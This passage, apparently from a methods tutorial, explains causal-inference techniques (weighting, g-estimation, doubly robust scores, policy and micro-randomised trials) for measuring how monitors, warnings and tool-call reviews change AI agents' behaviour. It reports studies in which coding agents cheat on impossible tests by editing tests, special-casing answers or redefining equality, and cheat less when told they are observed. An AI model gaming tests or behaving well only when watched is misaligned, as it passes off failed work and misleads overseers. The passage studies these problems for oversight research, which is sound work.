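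Robins and colleagues call the weighted data a *pseudopopulation*, in which a patient with a weight of 4 appears as four copies. In the pseudopopulation the measured history no longer predicts treatment, so a plain comparison gives the causal effect. When Robins and Rotnitzky introduced a related weighting method for patients who drop out of trials, statisticians were surprised and suspicious, because many believed that one should never adjust for a variable the treatment can affect. That rule is a good one for regressions, but in weighting the analyst uses L only to calculate the weights and doesn't hold it fixed when comparing outcomes.

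To evaluate a policy that responds to the context, the analyst keeps the episodes in which the overseer did what the policy would have done. For example, the policy of always giving the first warning and repeating it only in risky contexts matches 400 episodes, 96 of which ended unsafely. Each has a weight of 2.5, so the weighted total is 240 unsafe episodes per 1,000, or 24%. This estimate uses more episodes than the estimates for always warning and never warning, and weights them equally, because the policy resembles what the overseer was already doing.

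### Marginal structural models and stabilised weights

With ten decision points there are 1,024 possible sequences of warnings, and many of them may never occur in the log. A *marginal structural model* deals with this by assuming a pattern across sequences. It is "structural" because it describes potential outcomes and "marginal" because it describes their average over all contexts. For two warnings the full model is

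E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = 0.44 − 0.16a₁ − 0.16a₂ + 0.04a₁a₂.

The last term means that the warnings partly duplicate each other. This model has one coefficient for each of the four sequences, so it makes no assumption about how risk depends on the sequence. With ten warnings, an analyst might assume that risk depends only on how many the agent received, and regress the outcome on that number in the weighted data. The assumption can be wrong. Even with two warnings, a straight line would not quite fit, because going from no warnings to one lowers the risk by 16 points and going from one to two lowers it by 12.

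The pattern can also hold across policies. Richardson and Rotnitzky give the example of starting HIV treatment once the CD4 count falls below some threshold. Few patients follow any one threshold exactly, but if survival changes smoothly with the threshold, the analyst can pool information from neighbouring thresholds. The same approach would suit an overseer that warns when a monitor's score passes a threshold.

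Large weights are a problem because a few episodes can dominate the result. *Stabilised weights* reduce the problem by putting the overall probability of the warnings in the numerator:

SW = [P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁)] / [P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁, L)].

In 44% of the episodes without a first warning, the overseer gave no second warning either. The stabilised weight of an episode with no warnings is therefore 0.44 / 0.2 = 2.2 if the context was risky and 0.44 / 0.8 = 0.55 if it was calm. The 220 episodes with no warnings now have a total weight of 220 instead of 1,000, and the unsafe ones account for 96.8 of it, so the estimated unsafe rate is again 44%. Over the whole log, the stabilised weights average 1 and the original weights average 4.

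Stabilising the weights doesn't improve precision in this example, because risky episodes with no warnings still count four times as much as calm ones and the full model never pools different sequences. When a model does pool sequences, stabilising helps by keeping those with large weights from dominating the fit merely because they are rare.

Weighting fails when the model of the overseer is wrong. An analyst who left L out of that model would give all 220 episodes with no warnings the same weight and get the naive figure of 30.9%. Weighting also gives unstable answers when the overseer almost never makes one of the choices, and longer episodes make this worse.

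Another limitation of marginal structural models is that they average over contexts. Suppose a second warning helped agents in risky contexts but confused them in calm ones, and the two effects cancelled. The model would correctly estimate that always giving a second warning has no average effect, but an overseer who relied on that estimate would miss the better policy of giving one only in risky contexts.

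### G-estimation

G-estimation handles the warnings one at a time, from last to first. It estimates the *blip effect*, which is how intervening at one decision point changes the final outcome, given the history and a stated rule for what happens later (usually that no further interventions follow). A *structural nested model* is a set of assumptions about how blip effects depend on the history.

The second warning's blip effect is easy to find because no other warning comes after it. In risky contexts, the warning lowers the risk from 60% to 40%, so the blip is −0.2. In calm contexts, the blip is −0.1.

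The analyst then removes this effect from the data. For each episode with a second warning, they subtract the blip from the outcome (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe). Because the blip is negative, this adds 0.2 in a risky context and 0.1 in a calm one. A single value such as 1.2 is not a possible outcome, but the averages show what the risk would have been without the second warning. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, call this "peeling off" the effects.

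Of the 500 episodes without a first warning, 168 ended unsafely. The overseer gave second warnings in 240 risky episodes and 40 calm ones, so the correction adds 240 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 52, and the adjusted risk is (168 + 52) / 500 = 0.44. Of the 500 episodes with a first warning, 116 ended unsafely. The correction adds 80 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.1 = 24, so the adjusted risk is (116 + 24) / 500 = 0.28. The first warning's blip is 0.28 − 0.44 = −0.16.

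The effect of always warning is the first blip plus the average of the second. After a first warning, 20% of contexts are risky and 80% calm, so the second warning adds 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.12. The total is −0.28.

The −0.16 is the effect of the first warning when no second warning follows. If the overseer always gave a second warning, which is the best policy in this example, the first warning would lower the risk by only 12 percentage points, from 28% to 16%. Robins also developed a version of the method that defines the blip under the best possible later decisions. This version is useful for designing a policy, since a warning now may add little if a good overseer can still intervene later.

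With complicated histories, the analyst can't read the blips off a table and has to search for them. If the overseer's choice depends only on the recorded history, then among episodes with the same history the outcome without the second warning has the same average whether or not the overseer gave one. So the analyst tries different values until the adjusted outcomes match. In risky contexts, a guess of 0 leaves the groups at 40% and 60%, a guess of −0.1 puts them at 50% and 60%, and −0.2 makes them equal. The same idea becomes an equation that software can solve:

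Σ (A₂ − p) × (Y − ψA₂) = 0,

where p is the propensity of the second warning and ψ is the blip. The 400 risky episodes, with p = 0.8, give ψ = −0.2.

For longer sequences, *Estimating long‐term treatment effects in observational data* describes a version that uses standard regression. The analyst estimates the effect of the most recent treatment, subtracts it from the outcomes, and then repeats the process for each earlier treatment, working backwards.

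G-estimation requires a correct form for the blips and a good model of either the overseer or the outcome without further warnings. If the form is wrong, the estimate can still be useful. An analyst who assumed that the second warning has the same effect in every context would estimate that effect as −0.14, the average of −0.2 and −0.1 over the log's contexts. They would then estimate −0.138 for the first warning instead of −0.16, giving a total of −0.278. The errors offset each other well in this example, but they won't always.

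A structural nested model always allows for no effect, since the analyst can set every blip to zero. It therefore avoids the g-null paradox, which is why Robins developed it. If the propensities are known, a test of whether the warnings have any effect is valid in large samples even if the analyst chose a poor formula for the blips.

Vansteelandt and Joffe also find that g-estimation works better than weighting for histories in which the overseer nearly always does the same thing. These histories contain little information about the intervention and barely affect the g-estimate, but they produce the largest weights.

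Even so, researchers use g-estimation much less than the other methods. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, attribute this to its complicated theory and hard-to-interpret parameters. Vansteelandt and Joffe blame a lack of ready-made software. Also, when the outcome is binary, such as whether an agent takes an unsafe action, blips that add or subtract risk can lead to predictions below 0% or above 100%. Logistic blips prevent this, but knowing the propensities is then no longer enough to estimate them without bias.

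### When the three methods agree

All three methods estimate the effect at 28 points, but these estimates aren't three separate pieces of evidence. Benkeser and colleagues show that the g-formula and the weighting formula are algebraically the same quantity. G-estimation relies on sequential exchangeability, as the other two methods do, and if that assumption fails, all three could give the same wrong number.

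Agreement between the methods is more informative when the analyst has used regression models, because the methods then depend on different models. The g-formula uses the outcome model and simple weighting uses the model of the overseer, so an error in either model affects only one of these two methods. Richardson and Rotnitzky report that Robins trusts a finding only when several very different modelling strategies lead to it. If the methods disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one of the models is probably wrong.

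### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst can also combine an outcome model with weights in a single estimate. The result is *doubly robust*, which means with enough data it gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct, and the analyst doesn't need to know which.

For the policy of never warning, let b(L) be the outcome model's predicted risk in context L when there are no warnings, and let π(L) be the propensity of a second warning when there was no first one. The estimate is the average, over the 500 episodes without a first warning, of

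b(L) + [(1 − A₂) / (1 − π(L))] × (Y − b(L)).

The first term is the model's prediction. The second corrects it by taking the model's errors in only the episodes without a second warning and weighting them to represent all 500 episodes.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts the naive figure, 30.9%, in every context. The propensities are right, so the correction has a weight of 5 in risky contexts and 1.25 in calm ones. The model's predictions are 29.1 points too low for the risky episodes and 10.9 points too high for the calm ones. After weighting, the average correction is +13.1 points, which raises the estimate to the correct 44%.

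If the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly believes that the overseer gives second warnings by coin toss, weighting alone gives 27.2%. The combined estimate is still 44%, because the predictions are right on average in each context and the weighted errors sum to zero. If both models are wrong in these ways, the combined estimate is 30.9%, and combining them gains nothing.

In practice both models are usually somewhat wrong. Doubly robust estimates still tend to do better than estimates from either model alone, because their bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each model is off by about a tenth, the bias is on the order of a hundredth. Benkeser and colleagues explain that with several decision points, the estimate also remains correct if the propensities are right at the early points and the outcome models are right at the later ones.

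Double robustness is most useful when one of the two models is certain to be right. If a human decides when to warn, the analyst has to estimate the propensities and may do so poorly. If a program decides at random, it can record the exact probability it used each time. The outcome model can then be crude without biasing the effect estimate in large samples, although a better model makes the estimate more precise.

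Robins and Ritov proved in 1997 that this advantage can be decisive. They considered a history made up of many continuous measurements, with almost no restrictions on how it relates to the outcome. If the propensities are unknown, then for any estimator there is some possible truth under which the estimate is likely to be far off, however large the sample. Simple weighting is reliable when the propensities are known. Maximum likelihood and standard Bayesian methods ignore known propensities in this setting, so they fail even when the randomisation was perfect.

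## Trials that compare whole oversight policies

Known propensities make an analysis safer, but a *policy trial* avoids most of the analysis. The researcher randomly assigns each episode to one oversight policy before the agent starts, keeps that policy in force until the episode ends, and compares how often episodes under each policy end in an unsafe action.

### One coin toss per episode

Suppose a researcher ran the two-warning example as a trial, with 500 episodes under a policy of always warning and 500 under a policy of never warning. On average, 80 of the always-warned episodes (16%) and 220 of the never-warned ones (44%) would end unsafely. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the 28-point effect directly, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. The researcher doesn't need to record the context L or model how anyone reacts to it, because nothing that happens during an episode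 can change its group.

Trials of whole policies are especially useful when the overseer is a person. If a reviewer refuses a tool call because of an unlogged phone conversation, that biases an analysis of the log but not a policy trial. The policy being tested is "let this reviewer decide", which includes the reviewer's use of anything learned by phone.

A deployer usually wants to know whether to switch an overseer on, and a policy trial also estimates the effect of doing so. The estimate includes effects that begin before the overseer does anything. If the prompt mentions a monitor, the agent may change its behavior as early as the first step, and an analysis that starts at the first warning would miss that.

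Agents are easier to study this way than patients because a researcher can run the same task under every policy, which cancels out differences between tasks. Randomisation also works on live traffic. The ranking platform Arena randomly assigns an agent configuration to each user session, and one week's data covered 128,244 sessions. So far only the main model varies, but the method allows other components to vary too, and these could include an oversight policy. Arena compares each option with a baseline mix, usually equal shares of all the options. For oversight, never intervening would be a better baseline, since adding one bad policy to a mix makes all the others look better.

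### Coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating

Several recent experiments set the conditions for a whole episode and count how often coding agents cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easy to count by altering the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. In "one-off" tasks, one test expects a wrong answer, such as that 7 is not prime. In "conflicting" tasks, an added test contradicts an existing one. The agent is told to follow the specification, so if its code passes the tests, it has cheated. Some agents edited the tests or wrote code that recognises the faulty test and returns the expected answer. Others redefined equality so that any comparison succeeds.

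There are 103 short programming problems and 349 bugs from real software projects, each in both versions. Zhong and colleagues compared several conditions on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt | Real software | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
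| Stricter prompt | Real software | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop | Real software | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop | Real software | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. The option to stop let the agent request a human by submitting a set phrase, which ended the run at once. Part of the option's benefit may come from ending the run, since an agent that has stopped can't cheat later, but a deployer would get that benefit too. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

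Zhong and colleagues also restricted access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made agents worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks. Making them read-only avoided most of that loss and reduced cheating most in Claude Opus 4.1, which cheats mainly by editing tests. Both results cover only successful cheating, so agents may have tried to cheat just as often. An agent can hardly pass a contradictory test it can't see, and in the read-only condition the researchers undid any edits before scoring.

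*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the benchmark's 348 one-off software tasks and 66 of its 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken, for example because they didn't compile. These defects make the absolute cheating rates less reliable, but they matter less for comparisons between conditions, which share the same broken tasks.

Newer experiments confirm that small changes at the start of an episode can have large effects, though their size varies. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests or checkers. Each episode included a tool for reporting the fault, a written policy against cheating, both or neither, with 360 episodes in each group. The cheating rate was 23.6% with neither, 15.0% with only the tool, 9.7% with only the policy and 5.3% with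 both. If the two separate reductions had added up, the rate with both would have been 1.1%. Testing each measure alone therefore wouldn't have shown how well they work together.

A single line in the prompt reduced cheating less, to 16.9%. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more than its baseline when it had only the tool or only the policy, but with just 45 episodes per condition, chance may have contributed. Gomez had also excluded six models that rarely cheated, so the averages cover only models already known to cheat more often.

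In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which gave agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut, a prompt stressing valid results reduced cheating by only 6.2 percentage points, from a base rate above 50%. A prompt can also increase cheating. In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The agents without the sentence also worked in a team setting while the others worked alone, so the sentence may not explain the whole difference. Even so, policy trials should keep prompts identical except for the part under study.

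### What a policy trial leaves out

In the two-warning example, the trial's percentages, 16% and 44%, don't show how much each warning contributes or in which contexts it helps, so a deployer who wanted to interrupt agents less often wouldn't know which warnings to drop.

Each further policy needs its own group of episodes. To test nine policies for reviewing an agent's tool calls directly, Sawarni and colleagues ran 456 episodes under each, or 4,104 in total. They also estimated all nine effects from a single set of 2,280 episodes by randomising the reviews within each episode. Even so, they recommend testing promising findings in independent randomised trials, with the interventions and comparisons fixed in advance. That seems right to me, because randomising within episodes needs fewer episodes to find candidates, and policy trials can then confirm the few that a deployer might adopt.

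Trials need many episodes per group when the outcome is rare. If a policy halves the rate of unsafe actions from 2% to 1%, a trial needs about 2,300 episodes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Randomising episodes also fails to isolate the policy's effect if agents can see one another's work. When Vaid added one teammate's accepted cheat to a shared record, cheating by GPT-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%. If only half the agents in such a team had an overseer, cheats by the other half could spread to the overseen agents and hide much of the benefit, so researchers should randomise whole teams instead.

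### Comparing episodes from the first warning

When a monitor rarely gives warnings, it leaves most episodes unchanged, and those episodes add noise to the comparison. But analysing only the episodes in which it gave a warning undoes the randomisation.

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 episodes to a monitor that gives warnings and 1,000 to no monitor. These invented results separate the episodes in which the monitor warns, or would have warned, from the rest:

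| | Warning given or withheld | No warning called for | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in each group | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe with the monitor | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Unsafe without it | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The coin toss made the two groups of 1,000 episodes alike, so comparing them shows that the monitor lowers the unsafe rate from 14% to 10%. Comparing only the 200 episodes that had a warning with the whole unmonitored group would be misleading, because the monitor picked out those episodes when the agent was doing something risky, and nobody picked out the matching episodes in the other group. Since 30% of the episodes with a warning ended unsafely, that comparison would wrongly suggest that warnings add 16 percentage points of risk.

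Running the monitor silently in the control group fixes this. The monitor scores every proposed step as it would if live and records each warning it would have given, but the agent doesn't see the warnings. The analyst can then identify the 200 control episodes that would have had a warning and compare the two groups on just the episodes with real or recorded warnings, 30% against 50%.

This works because the monitor has not influenced either group before the first warning. Whether and when a first warning comes up depends only on the task and the agent's behaviour so far, which the coin toss balanced. It can therefore be treated as a trait the episode had from the start, even though nobody could observe it until later.

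Let Z be 1 if the monitor is live and 0 if it is silent, and let F be 1 if the monitor flags at least one step. Provided that the agent doesn't anticipate the monitor, two things follow. F has the same distribution in both groups, and episodes with F = 0 are equally likely to end unsafely in both, since the agent never receives a warning. The unflagged episodes therefore cancel out, and the effect of the policy is

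P(F = 1) × (E[Y | Z = 1, F = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0, F = 1]).

In the example, this is 0.2 × (30% − 50%) = −4 points, the same as the difference between the full groups, but the margin of error shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.9. Comparing the full groups would take more than twice as many episodes to reach that precision.

The argument applies only to the first warning. By the second, agents given live warnings have already read one and agents given silent warnings have read none, so comparing episodes from that point brings the selection problem back. The comparison at the first warning also estimates the effect of the whole policy from then on, including any later warnings, rather than the effect of the first warning alone.

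Web companies call this approach *trigger analysis*. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe its use at Microsoft, where some search features affect fewer than 0.1% of visits. One version discards everything before a user's first trigger and keeps everything after it. They also recommend checking the untriggered cases for differences between groups, since there shouldn't be any. In the monitor example, the monitor should flag about 20% of episodes in each group, and 5% of the unflagged episodes in each should end unsafely. A clear difference between groups in either figure would suggest that something reached the agent before the first warning.

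Multiplying the effect among flagged episodes by the share of episodes flagged is correct for a yes-or-no outcome, but Deng and Hu show that similar formulas can fail for ratios. In their example of two search users, the average time saved is 26 milliseconds, but a common formula gives 18. The same problem could arise with an outcome such as the share of an episode's tool calls that are unsafe.

The choice of outcome can also introduce selection into a randomised comparison. When Arena launched its agent ranking, one of its measures was whether an agent fixed its work after a user corrected it. (Arena revised its measures in November 2026.) The measure could include only sessions with a correction. If users correct a strong model mainly on hard problems, it could score worse than a weak model that users correct on easy ones.

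Silent monitoring also has a practical drawback in a live system, where the researcher would have to let the agent carry out steps that the monitor had flagged as dangerous. A sandbox avoids this danger, but the tasks are less realistic.

### Agents that expect to be watched

Now suppose that the prompt in the live group mentions the monitor and the prompt in the silent group doesn't. Of the 200 agents that would have taken a flagged step, 100 are easily deterred and avoid it, and 5 of these end unsafely. The other 100 carry on and get a warning, and 50 of them end unsafely. The remaining 800 episodes add 40 unsafe endings. The live group therefore has 95 unsafe endings, against 140 in the silent group, so the policy has prevented 45.

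The first-warning comparison shows no effect, since 50 of the 100 flagged episodes in the live group and 100 of the 200 in the silent group end unsafely, a rate of 50% in both. The announcement deterred some agents in the live group, so they are missing from this comparison and the harder cases remain. Comparing the full groups still gives the right answer.

A researcher can restore the first-warning comparison by telling both groups about the monitor, so that the agents have the same expectations. The comparison then estimates what the warnings add. If 70 of the 100 undeterred agents would end unsafely without a warning, a group that expects the monitor but gets no warnings has 115 unsafe endings. The researcher can separate the two effects by adding a group that is not told about the monitor. Expecting the monitor prevents 25 unsafe endings per 1,000 episodes, and the warnings prevent another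 20. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a control group that only expected oversight, and found that a monitor's questions reduced misbehaviour more than the expectation alone did.

How much real agents respond to a mere announcement of oversight seems to depend on the situation. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) added one sentence to the prompt of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 one-off tasks from ImpossibleBench. The model cheated on 22 tasks without the sentence, 8 when it said an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 when it said a person would review the work, and 6 when it said "This session is recorded." Success on 30 ordinary tasks barely changed. Ghosh later ran the recording notice and a fresh baseline side by side, and the model cheated on 6 tasks with the notice and 24 without it, so a change in the model over time is unlikely to explain the difference.

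Another sentence worked even better without mentioning an observer. It forbade special-casing the tests, and only 1 cheat remained. The other notices may also have worked by reminding the model of a norm, rather than by making it expect detection, and Ghosh's data can't separate the two explanations.

In an exploratory analysis of 55 cheats by three Claude models, 16 were already in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any tests. An overseer who waited for a series of failed tests would have acted too late to prevent these, but a notice at the start could have prevented them.

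*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge hints in their written reasoning, and found that telling them someone was observing that reasoning made no detectable difference. Models told this acknowledged the hints in 21.8% of trials, 1.1 percentage points more than models that were not told.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies what existing logs can establish about a proposed change to an agent, and includes the most direct test of announcing a gate. The test ran 400 combinations of task and random seed under three conditions: no gate, a gate that ends the episode when a monitor's score is too high, and the same gate announced in the prompt. The unannounced gate stopped 153 episodes, which was compatible with the prediction from logs of agents that had not been told about the gate. The announced gate stopped 181, and the prediction from the logs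 was too low by 7.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.2).

So the announcement led to more episodes with a step that the monitor scored as too risky, the opposite of deterrence. Zhao and colleagues note that the agents may not have been reacting to the announcement's meaning, since other changes to a prompt can also shift behaviour. Either way, the prediction is wrong for a deployer who plans to announce a gate, and only a trial of the announced version would reveal the error. Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 episodes under each of the three conditions. The announcement therefore led to 28 more stopped episodes with no visible gain in safety, although ten harmful episodes per group are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

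## Randomising interventions within an episode

Sawarni and colleagues randomise at every decision point, rather than once per episode as in a policy trial. Each episode then contains many small experiments, and an analyst can use the same episodes to study one tool, a class of tools, or a policy that nobody has run yet.

In one of their experiments, an agent operated a simulated phone with 33 tools. From 3,096 randomised episodes, they estimated the effects of reviewing 49 overlapping groups of tool calls, ranging from single tools to broad categories such as all contact operations. Testing a separate policy for each group, at the 456 episodes per policy they used elsewhere, would have taken more than 22,000 episodes. The method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs and doesn't require restoring an episode to an earlier state. However, the published intervals don't correct for testing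 49 groups, so two or three of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviewing did nothing.

### From phone prompts to tool calls

The design comes from mobile health. In *Micro-Randomized Trials*, Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015) wanted to know when a phone app should prompt its user, which can't be learned from an ordinary trial of the whole app. In a *micro-randomised trial*, the app randomly chooses whether to prompt at each decision point, often hundreds of times per person.

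Their example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Every evening it randomises, with equal probability, whether to ask the user to plan the next day's exercise. At five set times a day, it also randomises whether to suggest an activity. Over six weeks, that makes 42 randomisations per person for planning and 210 for suggestions. The analyst can compare each person with themselves at other times as well as with other people, so small trials can be enough. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a short-term effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if people were available for a suggestion only half the time. Researchers still use the design. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a trial in which an app picks one of three reminders at random at every scheduled mealtime.

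Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, connected these trials to the blip effects of g-estimation. They kept later treatments randomised as in the trial, rather than assuming that no treatment follows, so the effect depends on the trial's treatment probabilities. They therefore advise researchers to report those probabilities alongside the effect. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) introduced the name *causal excursion effect* for such quantities, because each compares brief departures from the trial's protocol.

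Most of this work measured what happened soon after a prompt, such as steps in the next hour, but oversight researchers usually care about how the episode ends. The closest match is the *distal* causal excursion effect from *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025), which measures how one prompt changes an outcome at the end of the study. Qian applied it to 37 HeartSteps participants and their daily step count in the final week. A suggestion earlier in the study raised that count by an estimated 69 steps on average (95% confidence interval −107 to 245). The estimate for the very first suggestion was 344 steps (−74 to 761), and the effect seemed to shrink as the study went on. Both intervals include zero, which is unsurprising when each suggestion is one of many and only 37 people took part. A single review may also barely change how a long agent episode ends, but agent researchers can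 run thousands of episodes.

### Freeze, record, assign, continue

The main example in Sawarni and colleagues' paper is the retail agent. At every proposed tool call, their program does the following:

1. It freezes the proposal, so that the call can neither run nor change. If the agent proposes several calls at once, they count as one decision point.
2. It records the history, including the frozen proposal and all earlier assignments.
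3. It assigns review or direct execution with equal probability.
4. Under review, a stronger model checks the call against the store's policy and the conversation. Without review, the call runs as proposed.
5. The agent continues until its next proposal, which goes through the same steps. When the episode ends, the program scores the outcome.

The agent commits to a proposal before the coin toss, so the toss can't affect whether the proposal is a cancellation or an address change. Reviewed and unreviewed cancellations are therefore comparable. If the agent knew the result before proposing a call, the comparison could have the same selection bias as a trial with an announced monitor.

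The intervention here is sending a call for review, whether or not the reviewer changes it. A reviewer that approves nearly every call will therefore have a small average effect, even if its rare corrections are valuable.

### Three effects of reviewing a cancellation

In this section, Y equals 1 if the retail customer's task succeeds, so a positive effect is good. The same formulas apply when Y records an unsafe action.

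Consider 1,000 invented episodes that each begin with a proposal to cancel an order. Without a review, the agent often cancels the wrong order and then proposes a second cancellation to put things right. A review makes this less common. Fair coins decide which cancellations get a review:

| First cancellation reviewed | Second cancellation | Episodes | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None proposed | 250 | 200 |
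| No | Not reviewed | 125 | 50 |
| No | Reviewed | 125 | 75 |
| Yes | None proposed | 400 | 320 |
| Yes | Not reviewed | 50 | 20 |
| Yes | Reviewed | 50 | 30 |

Let Y_t(a; π) be the outcome if the overseer makes choice a at decision point t and then follows policy π. The blip effect at a history h is

b(h; π) = E[Y_t(1; π) − Y_t(0; π) | H_t = h].

Usually there are too few episodes with any exact history, so Sawarni and colleagues average the blips over a group G of decision points, such as all proposed cancellations:

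τ(G; π) = E[sum of b(H_t; π) over decision points in G] / E[number of decision points in G].

Both averages are over the episodes that the coin tosses produced. Their two blip estimands differ in the policy π that the overseer follows afterwards.

*The blip with randomised continuation* is the effect of reviewing one proposal when a coin toss still decides whether each later proposal is reviewed. Of the 500 episodes whose first cancellation was reviewed, 370 succeeded (74%), compared with 325 of the 500 whose first cancellation was not reviewed (65%), so the first blip is 9 percentage points. At the second cancellation, 60% succeeded with review and 40% without, a blip of 20 points. Weighted by the 1,000 first cancellations and 350 second ones, the average is (1,000 × 9 + 350 × 20) / 1,350, or 11.9 points per proposal.

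*The blip with no-treatment continuation* is the effect of a review if no later review followed. Then 72% of episodes would succeed after a reviewed first cancellation (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%) and 60% after an unreviewed one (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%). The first blip is now 12 points, the second is still 20, and the average is 14.1.

*The policy gain* compares two policies from start to finish. Let π_G review everything in the group and nothing else, let π₀ never review, and let V be the expected outcome under a policy. The gain is

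Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(π₀).

Reviewing every cancellation gives a success rate of 76% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60%) and never reviewing gives 60%, so the gain is 16 points per episode.

The first blip shrinks from 12 points to 9 when later reviews are possible, because a later review can catch some of the same mistakes. Qian gives the formula β₁ − β₂pρ₁, where β₁ is the first blip with no later review, β₂ is the second blip, p is the probability of a later review, and ρ₁ is how much the first review reduces the chance of reaching the second decision point. In the example, this is 12 − 20 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9. If later reviews were certain, it would be 6. Two laboratories could therefore test the same reviewer on the same agent and correctly report different blips because one reviewed half of all calls and the other reviewed a tenth.

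In the example, the no-treatment blips add up to the policy gain if the second is weighted by how often the second cancellation occurs when the first is always reviewed. This frequency is 20%, so the gain is 12 + 0.2 × 20 = 16 points. The second cancellation occurs in 35% of the randomised episodes, and using that frequency instead would overstate the gain at 12 + 0.35 × 20 = 19 points.

The randomised-continuation blips do add up to 16 here (9 + 7), but this is a coincidence that arises because the coin is fair and there are at most two decision points, all in the group. The equality generally fails in longer episodes, or when the coin also assigns reviews to calls outside the group, which π_G would not review.

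### The augmented weighting score

Estimating the blip with randomised continuation doesn't require removing the effects of later reviews, because those reviews were already randomised in the data. When fair coins decide the reviews, comparing success rates is enough. Of the 675 reviewed cancellations, 475 were in successful episodes, against 395 of the 675 unreviewed ones, and the difference is again 11.9 percentage points.

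Sawarni and colleagues improve on this with *augmented inverse probability weighting*, the doubly robust approach applied to a difference. A model predicts the outcome from the history, giving m₁ with a review and m₀ without one. If e is the probability of review, the score for one decision is

D = m₁ − m₀ + (A/e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀).

The estimate for a group is the average score of its decisions. The first two terms of the score give the model's predicted effect. The remaining terms correct it using the model's error in predicting the one outcome that occurred.

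Suppose the model is badly wrong about second cancellations and predicts 90% success with review and 30% without, an effect of 60 points when the true effect is 20. Reviewed cancellations succeed 60% of the time, 30 points below the prediction. The review term is nonzero for only half of the decisions, but each of those has a weight of 2, so the term subtracts 30 points on average. Unreviewed cancellations succeed 40% of the time, 10 points above the prediction, so the last term subtracts another 10 on average. The average score is 60 − 30 − 10 = 20, which matches the true effect.

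The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are wrong. Given the history, a review happens with probability e, and dividing by e cancels that probability. The review term therefore averages to the true success rate with a review minus the prediction m₁, and adding m₁ back leaves the true rate. The same reasoning applies to the case without a review.

Good predictions still make the estimate more precise. An analyst who set all predictions to zero would also get 20 points on average, but would need about twice as many second cancellations to reach the same precision as with correct predictions.

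The argument also requires that the predictions for an episode don't depend on that episode's outcome. Otherwise, a flexible model could partly memorise the outcome, which would make its errors look smaller. Sawarni and colleagues therefore split the episodes into five parts and make the predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four, a technique called *cross-fitting*. They keep all decisions from one episode in the same part.

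### Removing the effects of later reviews

The blip with no-treatment continuation is harder to estimate, because it is defined with no later reviews, but the coin keeps assigning them. The analyst could keep only the episodes that happened to have no later reviews and weight them up, but few would remain. With ten more fair coin tosses, only one episode in 1,024 has no later reviews, which would leave about two of the retail experiment's 2,280 episodes per agent.

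G-estimation uses all of them by subtracting the effects of later reviews. Sawarni and colleagues adapt a procedure from Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*, which combines g-estimation with machine learning. It begins with a formula for the blip:

b(h; π) = f(h) · β_s.

Here f(h) is a list of numbers describing the history, such as whether the agent is proposing a cancellation and whether an earlier call returned an error. The coefficients β_s measure how much the effect of a review changes with each of these numbers in phase s of the episode. The retail agent moves through four phases: before it has identified the customer, before it has looked up an order or product, before it has successfully changed anything in the database, and after such a change. Pooling decisions by phase makes more sense than pooling them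 by step number, because episodes differ in length and the twentieth call in one may have little in common with the twentieth in another.

For each decision, the analyst then corrects the outcome for everything the coin did later that the policy π would not have done:

corrected Y = Y − Σ (A_j − π(H_j)) × f(H_j) · β_s(j),

where the sum covers later decisions j. The bracket is 1 if the coin assigned a review that π would have skipped, −1 if the coin skipped a review that π would have made, and 0 if they agree. For the policy of never reviewing, the correction simply subtracts the blip of every later review.

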